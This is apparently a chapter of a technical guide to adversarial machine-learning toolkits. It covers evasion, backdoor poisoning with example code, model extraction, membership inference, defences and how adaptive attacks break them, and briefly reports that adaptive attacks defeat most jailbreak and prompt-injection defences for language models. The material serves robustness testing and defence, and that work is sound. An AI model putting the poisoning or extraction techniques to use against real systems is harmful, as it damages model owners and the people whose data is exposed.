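$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+r\,u_b)\,u_b .$$

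Here $u_b$ is a random direction, $r$ is a small distance, $B$ is the number of tries, and $\phi$ is $+1$ if the model gives the wrong answer and $-1$ if it doesn't. The average points away from the boundary, much as a true gradient would. The attack takes a step in this direction, then uses binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original.

ART's settings for the Boundary Attack are easy to misread. `epsilon` is the initial size of the step towards the original image, not a perturbation budget, which this attack doesn't have. `targeted` is on by default, unlike in most of ART's attacks. By default, the attack tries at most 100 random starting images. The search can't start if the model gives none of them the required wrong answer, which is likely when the attacker wants one particular class out of 1,000. Passing a real image of the target class as `x_adv_init` avoids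 this.

### Poisoning, extraction and membership inference

For most of ART's evasion attacks, `generate` returns modified inputs of the same shape as the originals, so a script can run ten of these attacks in a loop. The other three kinds of attack produce different outputs, so they don't fit this pattern.

**Poisoning.** The simplest poisoning attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.poisoning* reference is `PoisoningAttackBackdoor`, which doesn't need a model. The developer supplies some training images, the label that the trigger should produce, and a function that adds the trigger to an image. The code below puts a white square in the corner of some handwritten digits and labels them all as 7.

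```python
import numpy as np
from art.attacks.poisoning import PoisoningAttackBackdoor

def add_square(images):
    images = images.copy()
    images[:, :, -4:, -4:] = 1.0        # white, bottom right
    return images

seven = np.eye(10)[7]                   # the label 7, one-hot
backdoor = PoisoningAttackBackdoor(add_square)
x_bad, y_bad = backdoor.poison(x_train[:500], y=seven, broadcast=True)
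```

The attack returns the poisoned images and their new labels. The developer mixes them into the training data and trains the model as usual. The *Poisoning Attacks* tutorial for SecML-Torch, another PyTorch toolkit, explains that this works because the model learns to associate the trigger with the chosen label.

Measuring the attack's success takes at least two numbers, the model's accuracy on clean test images and the attack success rate. Accuracy on clean images should hardly fall, because otherwise the owner would notice. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger, excluding real sevens, that the model labels as 7. Running the same test on a model trained without poison is a useful check, since a white square might cause errors in any model. Armory, a testing platform that runs ART's poisoning attacks, has four main measures, the first of which is accuracy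 on clean test data. For comparison, it also offers a "perfect filter" that removes exactly the poisoned training examples.

A person inspecting this training data would see images of 3s labeled 7. ART's clean-label backdoor avoids this by leaving every label unchanged. By default, it poisons a third of the images in the target class. It first alters each of these images within a set limit, which requires a substitute model with gradients, and then adds the trigger. The alterations make the digit itself harder to learn from, so the model relies on the trigger instead.

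Gradient matching is a subtler attack, in which the attacker chooses images that the finished model should misclassify, then makes small changes to other training images so that training on them has the same effect as training on the chosen images with the wrong labels. The default settings allow up to eight attempts of 250 training rounds each, so the attack takes far longer than pasting squares into images.

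Outputs vary even within the poisoning module, so a script that works for one attack may need changes for another. Most attacks return examples and labels, but the hidden-trigger attack returns examples and their positions in the data set, and some attacks return a poisoned model.

**Extraction.** ART's `CopycatCNN` takes the wrapper of the model to be copied, unlabeled images, and a second wrapper around an untrained network. It labels the images with the first model's predictions and trains the second network on them. It returns the trained copy, but ART doesn't score it, so the developer has to choose a measure.

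A stolen copy of a model can be judged by its accuracy on test data, which matters if the thief wants to sell a competing service. It can also be judged by how often it agrees with the original, mistakes included, which matters if the thief wants to rehearse evasion attacks on it. If the original is right on 95% of inputs and the copy on 93%, they may agree on as few as 88% or as many as 98%.

An attacker can copy a simple model without training a new one. If the spam filter reports its probability, four queries are enough to recover its bias and three weights. The input $(0,0,0)$ returns 0.310, so the bias is $\ln(0.310/0.690)=-0.8$. The input $(1,0,0)$ returns 0.769, which corresponds to a score of 1.2, so the first weight is $1.2+0.8=2$. Two more queries give the other two weights. A neural network with millions of weights is harder to recover exactly, so `CopycatCNN` trains a model to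 imitate it.

**Membership inference.** `MembershipInferenceBlackBox` takes the model's wrapper, some records that were in the training data and some that weren't. It trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart from the model's outputs, then returns 1 for each new record it classifies as training data and 0 for the others. A model's owner has both sets of records, but a real attacker usually doesn't and would first have to train imitation models on similar data.

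IBM Research scores these attacks by accuracy, precision and recall. Suppose the developer tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and the attack flags 700 of the members and 400 of the non-members. Its accuracy is 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its recall, the share of members it finds, is 70%. Its precision, the share of flagged records that are members, is 64%.

Precision depends heavily on how common members are. If only one person in 100 was in the training data, the same attack would flag an average of about 40 non-members and 0.7 members per 100 people, so its precision would be below 2%. An accuracy only slightly above 50% isn't always reassuring, because the attack may determine membership with near certainty for a few unusual people and do no better than guessing for the rest.

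Even a very crude rule can succeed: call a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the accuracy of this rule is

$$\frac12+\frac{\text{training accuracy}-\text{test accuracy}}{2}.$$

If a model correctly classifies 100% of its training data and 80% of new data, an attacker can tell with 60% accuracy whether an example was in the training data. Developers can calculate this from the training and test accuracy they already have, before installing anything.

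### Text attacks in four parts

TextAttack's attacks share more code than ART's do. Morris and colleagues noticed that most published text attacks differ in only a few respects, so they split every attack into four parts that users can swap.

The goal function tests whether the attack has succeeded, for example whether the classifier's answer has changed. The transformation generates possible changes, such as replacing a word with a similar one. The constraints rule out changes that alter the meaning or grammar too much. The search method determines which of the remaining changes to try and in what order. Two of the toolkit's ready-made attacks, called recipes, combine these components as follows.

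| Part | HotFlip | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | any wrong class | any wrong class |
| Transformation | word swaps chosen by gradient | swaps with words of similar meaning |
| Constraints | similar word, same part of speech, limited number of swaps | similar word, same part of speech, similar sentence |
| Search | beam search, which keeps several partial solutions | greedy search, most important words first |

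In the earlier example of a review praising a "perfect performance by the actor", a greedy search first deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's confidence falls. Deleting "perfect" probably lowers it most, so the search replaces that word first. The transformation generates replacements, the constraints remove unsuitable ones, and the search tries the rest until "spotless" makes the classifier label the review negative.

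The search method determines how many times an attack must query the model. If a sentence has 20 words and each has 50 possible replacements, there are about $10^{34}$ versions of it. A greedy search that ranks the words and then changes three of them needs about 170 queries. It can miss an attack that works only when two words change together, so a failed greedy search is weak evidence of robustness.

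Interchangeable parts also make comparisons fairer. A researcher can rerun TextFooler and HotFlip under the same constraints to see how much of the difference in their results remains. The inventor of a new attack can often add it by writing only the part that is new.

The constraints miss some changes in meaning, so some attacks counted as successful will have produced reviews that really are negative. A person has to read a sample of the results to estimate how many.

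### Counterfit and other borrowed attacks

Counterfit, a command-line tool Microsoft released in 2021, lets security testers run attacks from other libraries, mainly ART and TextAttack, through a single interface. It also offers ordinary image and text distortions from Meta's AugLy, but contains few attack algorithms of its own.

The tester describes the system under test in a short Python class, called a target. The class specifies the data type, the input shape and the possible outputs, and includes a function that sends inputs to the system and returns its predictions. Counterfit then wraps this function as the chosen library requires, using an ART estimator for ART attacks or TextAttack's equivalent for text attacks. The tester selects a target and an attack, sets the options and starts the run, much as penetration testers do with tools for ordinary software.

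This suits testers who don't know the model's framework and may never see its weights, but it limits them to black-box attacks such as HopSkipJump and most of TextAttack's recipes.

SecML-Torch borrows on a smaller scale. Its *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd* lets the user choose between its own version of PGD and those of Foolbox and Adversarial Library, and gives an error message if the chosen library isn't installed. This makes it easy to check one implementation against another. But borrowing makes a tool depend on every library it wraps. If ART renames a setting, Counterfit's maintainers have to change their code too, and any bug in an ART attack also affects Counterfit.

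### Counting attacks

Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, recorded the number of attacks in 28 open-source tools. These are some of their counts:

| Toolkit | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Counterfit | 82 |
| ART | 74 |
| Foolbox | 55 |
| Torchattacks | 34 |
| CleverHans | 18 |
| TextAttack | 16 |
| AutoAttack | 4 |

Counterfit has the most attacks, 82, because it includes attacks from other toolkits. Many of them are presumably among ART's 74 and TextAttack's 16, so adding the three totals would count the same code twice. ART's repository has 13,057 commits (recorded changes to the code) and Counterfit's has 64, which is consistent with this explanation, although companies sometimes develop software privately and publish it in a few large commits.

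Evasion makes up 89.1% of the 585 attacks counted across the 28 tools. That leaves about 64 entries for poisoning, extraction and everything else, and some of those are probably duplicates too. A developer can check a PGD result against many other libraries but has far fewer options for checking an extraction result from ART.

Sources give different counts of the attacks in ART, partly because the library keeps growing. The paper on version 1.0, by Nicolae and colleagues, covers only evasion attacks. It lists 17 but describes 18, because the list has one entry for Carlini and Wagner's attack and the descriptions treat the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ versions separately.

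The attacks in ART's current documentation can be counted in more ways. The list of evasion attacks is roughly alphabetical, and its first part, from Adversarial Patch to Frame Saliency, contains 25 classes. Four are versions of the adversarial patch and three are versions of Feature Adversaries, so counting each method once leaves 20. Treating the three Carlini and Wagner attacks on images as one method leaves 18. This part of the list also includes AutoAttack, which is a bundle of other attacks. Further down, it is debatable whether the basic iterative method is a separate attack, since ART implements it as PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget and no random start.

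A total for ART also depends on whether it includes the poisoning, extraction and inference modules. Owotogbe and colleagues worked from each tool's documentation and related papers. Their figure of 74 is plausible if they counted classes in all the modules, but it would be much too high as a count of distinct evasion methods. The total is also a poor guide for choosing a toolkit. AutoAttack has the fewest attacks in the table, but a developer testing an image classifier against a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget would learn more from its four than from dozens of variations on the adversarial patch.

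## The countermeasures a toolkit supplies, and how they fail

Most toolkits can attack a model but not help defend it. Owotogbe and colleagues found no countermeasures in 15 of their 28 tools, including Foolbox, TextAttack and Torchattacks, and only one in CleverHans. They counted 37 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), almost three times as many as in any other tool, while ART's website lists 29. The difference probably comes from how they are counted, as it did with attacks. For example, ART's preprocessing module has 16 methods but 24 classes, because four methods have three versions each.

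ART divides its countermeasures into five families by the stage at which they act. Training methods change how the model learns, and model transformation builds a new model from a trained one. Preprocessing alters each input before the model receives it, input detectors flag suspicious inputs, and postprocessing alters the model's output before the user sees it. Across the 28 tools, training methods make up 41.1% of all countermeasures and preprocessing makes up 33.0%.

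### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the worst change the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

For the spam filter in the previous section, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker lower a spam message's score by up to 0.6, so adversarial training subtracts 0.6 from every spam message's score and adds 0.6 to every other message's score before computing the loss. This penalty grows with the size of the weights, so training pushes a feature's weight towards zero if the feature barely helps to recognise spam.

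A neural network has no such formula, so the training program runs an attack, usually PGD, on every batch and trains on the altered inputs the attack produces. This takes a lot of computation. `AdversarialTrainerMadryPGD`, in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.trainer*, runs seven attack steps per batch and makes 205 passes through the training data by default. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, ordinary training of that length computes about 10 million gradients, one per image per pass. The attack adds another 72 million, so a run that would have taken six hours takes about two days.

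The model also loses accuracy on ordinary images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2018), whose method this class follows, reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.5% to 45.8% under PGD but fell from 95.2% to 87.3% without an attack. TRADES, another of ART's trainers, has a `beta` setting for balancing accuracy under attack against accuracy on ordinary images.

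ART also includes "Fast is Better than Free", a method that replaces the seven attack steps with one. It takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training, instead of eight times as much, but according to ART's documentation, its effectiveness depends on details such as the learning-rate schedule.

The default budget of 8 in `AdversarialTrainerMadryPGD` is meant for pixel values from 0 to 255. If a developer's images run from 0 to 1, the same budget lets the attack turn any image into any other, and the model trains on images that may not match their labels. ART's general-purpose `AdversarialTrainer` can cause a similar problem. It accepts any evasion attack, including DeepFool, which has no budget, and it trains on failed attempts as well as successful ones, so some training images may be mostly noise.

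Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A model trained to resist faint $\ell_\infty$ noise may still fail when the image is rotated or has a sticker on it. Adversarial training has still held up better than most alternatives, and most of the top-ranked models on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, are adversarially trained.

### Defensive distillation

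ART's example of model transformation is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's answers. Both networks use a softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$F_i=\frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities less extreme. The first network, trained at a high temperature, might give an image an 80% probability of being a 7 and a 15% probability of being a 1. The developer uses these probabilities as labels to train the second network at the same temperature, then sets the temperature back to 1 and deploys the second network.

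Suppose there are two classes and $T=100$. For the second network to be 95% confident during training, its logit for the right class must exceed the other by $100\cdot\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx294$. At a temperature of 1, the same gap gives the wrong class a probability of about $10^{-128}$, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss also becomes zero, so FGSM has no direction in which to change the input.

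An attacker can still use the logits to work out how to change the image. Carlini and Wagner's attack does this, and it fooled distilled networks on 100% of the images tested. Distillation had made the networks harder to attack with the usual loss, but it had not made them more robust.

The defensive distillation class in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.transformer.evasion* has no temperature setting, only a batch size and a number of training rounds. A developer who wants the published method has to build the temperature into both the original and the distilled network.

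### Preprocessing the input

Feature squeezing stores each pixel with fewer bits, in the hope that small changes will disappear in the rounding. For pixels between 0 and 1 and $b$ bits, Nicolae and colleagues give the formula

$$x\leftarrow\frac{\lfloor x\,(2^b-1)\rfloor}{2^b-1}.$$

With three bits, pixels of 0.50 and 0.55 both become 0.43, which removes an attacker's change of 0.05. But a pixel of 0.58 becomes 0.57, so a change of 0.08 from 0.50 crosses a threshold and grows to 0.14.

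Other preprocessors also remove fine detail. JPEG compression discards rapid variations within small squares of the image. Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Total variance minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the simplest image that fits them. PixelDefend and DefenseGAN use a second neural network to replace the input with something closer to the training data. ART also has MP3 compression and resampling for sound, and compression for video.

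Some of the default settings in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's `art.defences.preprocessor` do very little. Feature squeezing defaults to eight bits, which ordinary images already have. Every preprocessor has one switch for training and one for prediction, and both are off by default in `InverseGAN`, a relative of DefenseGAN. A developer who attaches `InverseGAN` to a wrapper without changing these defaults will be testing an undefended model.

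### Detecting bad inputs and bad training data

An input detector flags suspected attacks without changing the model. `BinaryInputDetector`, in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's `art.defences.detector.evasion`, is a second classifier that the developer trains on clean examples labeled 0 and attacked examples labeled 1. A variant classifies the activations in one of the model's inner layers instead of the input. The subset scanning detector needs no such training and searches for groups of activations that are unusual compared with those of clean data.

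The developer has to decide what happens to a flagged input, and that choice affects the score. If every rejected attack counts as a success for the defence, a detector that rejects everything gets perfect robust accuracy. A fair test therefore also counts the clean inputs the detector rejects.

A trained detector can be fooled like any other classifier. If $t$ is the class the attacker wants and $D$ is the detector's score for "attacked", the attacker can look for a change that minimises

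$$L(x+\delta,\,t)+\lambda\,D(x+\delta),$$

raising $\lambda$ if the detector keeps objecting. ART has a wrapper that makes this test easier. It combines a classifier and a detector into one model with an extra class for "attacked", so an ordinary targeted attack has to get past both.

ART's detectors for poisoned training data have a different task, because the developer has the whole data set and can take as long as necessary. Nicolae and colleagues describe activation clustering, which first trains a network on the suspect data and records the activations of its last hidden layer for every example. For each label, it then reduces the activations to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters.

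In the earlier example of a poisoning attack, the attacker labeled digits with a white square as 7. The network recognizes real sevens by their shape and the poisoned images by the square, so the two groups produce different activations. The algorithm always splits the activations into two clusters, even when the data is clean, so someone has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. ART provides several clues, including the clusters' relative size and the distance between them. If about 450 poisoned images are mixed with 6,000 real sevens, a cluster with 7% of the images is worth inspecting.

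IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, which announced the method in 2018, reports good results against known backdoor attacks. An attacker who knows about the clustering would try to make poisoned examples whose activations resemble those of the real sevens.

### Postprocessing the output

The methods in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.postprocessor* hide some of the information in a model's scores. One rounds the scores, another adds random noise, and a third returns only those above a cutoff. These methods mainly help against attackers who depend on the scores, such as someone copying the model or running a black-box attack like ZOO.

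The default rounding, to three decimals, is too weak to protect a simple model. In the earlier example, the attacker recovered the spam filter's weights from probabilities rounded to three decimals. Rounding to one decimal distorts his estimate more. He sees 0.3 and 0.8 instead of 0.310 and 0.769, and estimates the first weight as 2.2 instead of 2.0. He can improve the estimate by choosing more inputs and finding where the rounded value changes.

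Noise also affects honest users. If a model with two classes scores them 0.6 and 0.4, ART's default noise reverses the answer about 24% of the time. An attacker can remove most of the noise by sending the same input 400 times and averaging the replies, which reduces its standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.01.

### Gradient masking

Feature squeezing and defensive distillation both stop gradient attacks by making the gradient useless. This effect, called gradient masking, is easy to mistake for robustness because the attack runs normally but finds no adversarial examples.

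Suppose the spam filter's owner adds a step that rounds each feature to one decimal place. A tiny change to the message $(0.5, 0.4, 0.2)$ now has no effect on the score, so the exact gradient is zero. FGSM leaves the message unchanged whatever its budget, and the filter appears robust in the test. But the rounding has made the filter easier to fool. Changing each feature by 0.051 gives $(0.449, 0.451, 0.149)$, which rounds to $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$ and scores $-0.2$. Without the rounding, the spammer needed a budget of about 0.067.

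Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe how to get a useful gradient back. If the defence contains a step $g$ that has no useful gradient, the attacker runs the real step when computing the model's answer but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Because most preprocessing returns something close to its input, $g(x)\approx x$, the simplest approximation is to pretend that the step isn't there:

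$$\nabla_x L\big(g(x),y\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_z L(z,y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

On the spam filter, this gives the gradient from before the rounding, $(-0.80, 0.40, -1.20)$, and FGSM succeeds again. The technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.

According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation, ART's preprocessors use this approximation by default. A few need a better one. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels, so the output has a different shape from the input. For this encoding, ART uses the approximation that Athalye and colleagues devised, which replaces each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp.

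Random defences need a different answer. If the defence shifts every image by a random amount, a gradient computed for one shift may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages over many random draws $t_1,\dots,t_K$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(t_k(x),y\big).$$

ART's wrapper for this is `ExpectationOverTransformations`. With 30 draws per step, a PGD attack of 100 steps computes 3,000 gradients per image instead of 100, so developers are tempted to skip the wrapper. They should also query a random defence more than once per image. If the defence misclassifies an altered image 20% of the time, an attacker who can try ten times has an 89% chance of success.

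The unlimited-budget test described earlier can reveal gradient masking. Comparing attacks can also reveal it, because a one-step attack shouldn't beat one with many steps, and a black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box attack.

### Attacking the bare model

A developer can avoid these complications by attacking the model without its defence and then passing the altered images through the defended version. This measures robustness only against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, so the score is usually too high.

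Suppose a model is protected by spatial smoothing, which applies a median filter with a window of 3 by 3 pixels, and an attacker is allowed to change five pixels. An attack designed for the unprotected model might scatter five white dots over a black background. The filter removes all of them, because each window contains at most two white pixels out of nine, and the defence looks perfect. But an attacker who knows about the filter can arrange the dots in a plus sign. The window around the centre then contains five white pixels, so the median is white and the central dot survives.

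In ART, the developer includes a preprocessor in the attack by passing it to the wrapper. The code below continues the earlier digit example and compares the two tests.

```python
from art.attacks.evasion import ProjectedGradientDescent
from art.defences.preprocessor import SpatialSmoothing

defended = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=model,
    loss=torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(),
    input_shape=(1, 28, 28),
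    nb_classes=10,
    clip_values=(0.0, 1.0),
    preprocessing=(0.1307, 0.3081),
    preprocessing_defences=[SpatialSmoothing(window_size=3, channels_first=True)],
)

clean = defended.predict(x_test).argmax(axis=1) == y_test
for name, target in [("bare", classifier), ("defended", defended)]:
    attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(target, eps=0.1, eps_step=0.01, max_iter=40)
    x_adv = attack.generate(x=x_test)
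    attacked = defended.predict(x_adv).argmax(axis=1) == y_test
    print(name, (clean & attacked).mean())
```

Both lines of output describe the defended model, but only the second attack took the filter into account. Neither attack is guaranteed to be stronger, since ignoring a median filter is a crude approximation. The developer should count an image as robust only if it survives both, and should be suspicious if the attack on the bare model succeeds more often.

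ART treats postprocessing differently, leaving it out of the gradients. This helps the tester, because rounding the scores can't mask gradients computed from the unrounded scores.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing comes with a proof. Instead of classifying the input once, the developer adds Gaussian noise to it many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

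$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If the noise is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, then $\Phi^{-1}$ gives 1.28 and $-1.28$, and the certified radius is $0.25\times2.56\approx0.64$.

The formula holds because moving the input by a distance $r$ also moves the cloud of noisy copies by $r$. If $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much. In the worst case, the winning class keeps a $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$ share of the votes. At $r=0.64$ this is $\Phi(1.28-1.28)=50\%$, and the runner-up can tie. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works or which attack is used.

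A radius of 0.64 covers brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel digit image by about 0.023, or six steps on the scale from 0 to 255. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers brightening each colour value by less than half a step. The proof applies only to changes within this $\ell_2$ radius, so it doesn't cover a large sticker.

The developer also has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling, and should use a cautious estimate. Even if all the noisy copies get the same answer, 100 copies certify a radius of only 0.75 at 99.9% confidence, while 1,000 certify 1.23 and 100,000 certify 1.91. A system that has to answer in milliseconds may not have time to classify enough copies. More noise would increase the radius but also hide more of the image.

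Nicolae and colleagues describe ART's randomized smoothing wrapper as suitable for classifiers that already work well under Gaussian noise. An ordinary model usually doesn't, so the developer first trains it on noisy images, using ART's `GaussianAugmentation` preprocessor.

### What happened to published defences

Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but came without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. The researchers wrote attacks that defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly, under the conditions set out in each defence's own paper.

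ART contains several of the defences they tested, or close relatives. The table also shows whether ART's documentation attaches a warning.

| Countermeasure | Data | Accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attack | Warning in ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance minimisation, JPEG compression | ImageNet | 0% | yes |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0% | yes |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 9% | yes |
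| DefenseGAN | MNIST | 55% | no |
| Madry and colleagues' adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | yes |

The rows use different data and perturbation budgets, so DefenseGAN's 55% on handwritten digits doesn't show that it is a better defence than adversarial training, which scored 47% on photographs. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't rely on gradient masking, and the attacks didn't reduce its accuracy far below the published figure.

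After this, researchers knew they had to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all 13 defences they took from leading conferences, most of which had already faced adaptive attacks by their own inventors. One defence was a network that passed on only the largest activations in each layer, which made its output jump constantly and its gradient useless. Its inventors had reported about 50% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the gradient by averaging over many random points near the image, and accuracy fell below 1%.

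The result shows that trying to test a defence with adaptive attacks didn't guarantee a sound evaluation. It doesn't show that every defence of the period would have failed, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 they tested. Their explanation is that no single method would have defeated all 13 and that adaptive attacks can't be automated. If they are right, a toolkit can supply parts for an adaptive attack, such as BPDA and averaging, but somebody still has to study the defence and combine the parts.

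Defences for language models have followed the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and against hostile instructions hidden in the text a model reads. Most were first reported to have attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

### Broken defences stay in the library

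When a new attack defeats a defence, the defence's code still runs and its tests still pass, so nothing forces the maintainers to remove it. ART's maintainers even added defensive distillation after Carlini and Wagner's attack had defeated it. Version 1.0 already included the attack, but Nicolae and colleagues don't list defensive distillation among that version's defences. Defeated defences also reach users through other software. The example code in *How to Create Defenses*, a guide for the ART-based library HEART, imports two of them, defensive distillation and total variance minimisation.

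In ART's documentation, ten of the 16 preprocessing methods carry the warning "Please keep in mind the limitations of defences", usually with links to critical papers. The other six, including DefenseGAN and MP3 compression, have no warning. Some of the links aren't much help. Those for CutMix, a way of training on images pasted together from two others, lead to a general guide to evaluation and to a paper about feature squeezing that predates CutMix.

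Two of the adversarial trainers come with a warning that the method needs very careful evaluation in each case, but TRADES, several newer trainers, the input detectors and the postprocessors have no such warning. The entry for defensive distillation describes the result as "a robuster classifier" and links to the paper that proposed the method. Nicolae and colleagues were also more optimistic in their own paper than the current documentation is, writing that JPEG compression can "dramatically reduce" the effect of attacks.

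Broken defences are still worth keeping because they help researchers check new attacks. If a new attack can't defeat defensive distillation, it probably has a bug or is too weak to test anything newer. Researchers also need the old code to reproduce published results and to show that a new defence improves on earlier ones.

Another reason is that defences might work better together. IBM Research listed combining them among the main differences between ART and similar projects, but acknowledged that attackers who know about a defence can bypass it efficiently. An extra defence can stop careless attackers and make others take more time and use more queries, which may be enough for a company running a spam filter.

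Against an adaptive attacker, however, adding a second defence can reduce accuracy. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of about 80% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. They attributed the lower accuracy to the combined model having trained against a weaker attack, designed to work through the encoding.

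## Measuring robustness with a fixed set of attacks

Few developers have time to design an adaptive attack for every model they test. A quicker first step is to run several different attacks and count an image as robust only if all of them fail on it.

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. Attack A fools it on 40 of the 90 and attack B on 35, with 20 images in both groups. Together the attacks fool the model on $40+35-20=55$ images, which leaves a robust accuracy of 35%. A developer who ran only attack A would have reported 50%. Averaging the two results gives 52.5%, so adding attack B would seem to make the model more robust. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists averaging among the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

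The true figure may be below 35%, because a third attack could break more images. Computing it exactly is impractical. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, so no known method solves it quickly as the network grows. For a few models, a proof gives a lower limit. One CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard provably keeps at least 32.24% accuracy under any attack within the budget, and the attacks tried so far leave it with 32.64%, so the true value is between the two. But this network gets only 44.73% of ordinary images right. Most of the more accurate models have no such proof, and nobody knows how far their true robustness is below the measured figure.

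### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Running several attacks helps only if they fail on different images. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore combined four attacks that work in different ways and called the result AutoAttack. They fixed all the settings in advance, so the user chooses only the norm and the budget:

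```python
from autoattack import AutoAttack

adversary = AutoAttack(model, norm="Linf", eps=8/255)
x_adv = adversary.run_standard_evaluation(x_test, y_test)
```

The first attack is Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, with the usual cross-entropy loss and 100 steps. The second is Auto-PGD with a different loss, run nine times per image, each time aimed at a different one of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. These runs cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but leave out 990 on ImageNet. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, much as DeepFool does, and also tries nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

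Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, so a fragile model fails quickly. An image that survives every attack takes about 1,900 gradient steps and the 5,000 queries.

A tutorial reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, an index page for a copy of the project's code, shows this on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classifies 46 of them correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy breaks 19 of those, and Auto-PGD with the second loss breaks one of the remaining 27, which leaves 52% of the 50 images correctly classified. Foolbox's ordinary PGD had left 58%. On the full test set of 10,000 images, the same model scores 59.53% under all four attacks, because the sample of 50 happened to be harder than average. With so few images, a score can easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction, compared with about one point for 10,000.

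Croce and Hein ran each of the four attacks separately on 49 models from published papers. The table shows how often each attack gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's paper had reported, and its largest gap on any model from the best of the four attacks' results.

| Attack | Lower than the published result | Largest gap to the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 models | 89 points |
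| Auto-PGD, second loss | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

Square Attack was the most effective attack on all nine handwritten-digit models, though it looks like the weakest. It was also the most effective on the network from the previous section that passes on only the largest activations in each layer. It cut that network's accuracy from 79% to 20%, while FAB didn't fool the network on a single image.

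### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size that the user has to tune. Auto-PGD starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range, and halves them when progress stalls.

In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, which at the first check means 16 or fewer of the 22. It also does so if the previous check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss found hasn't risen since. After each halving, the attack continues from the best point found so far.

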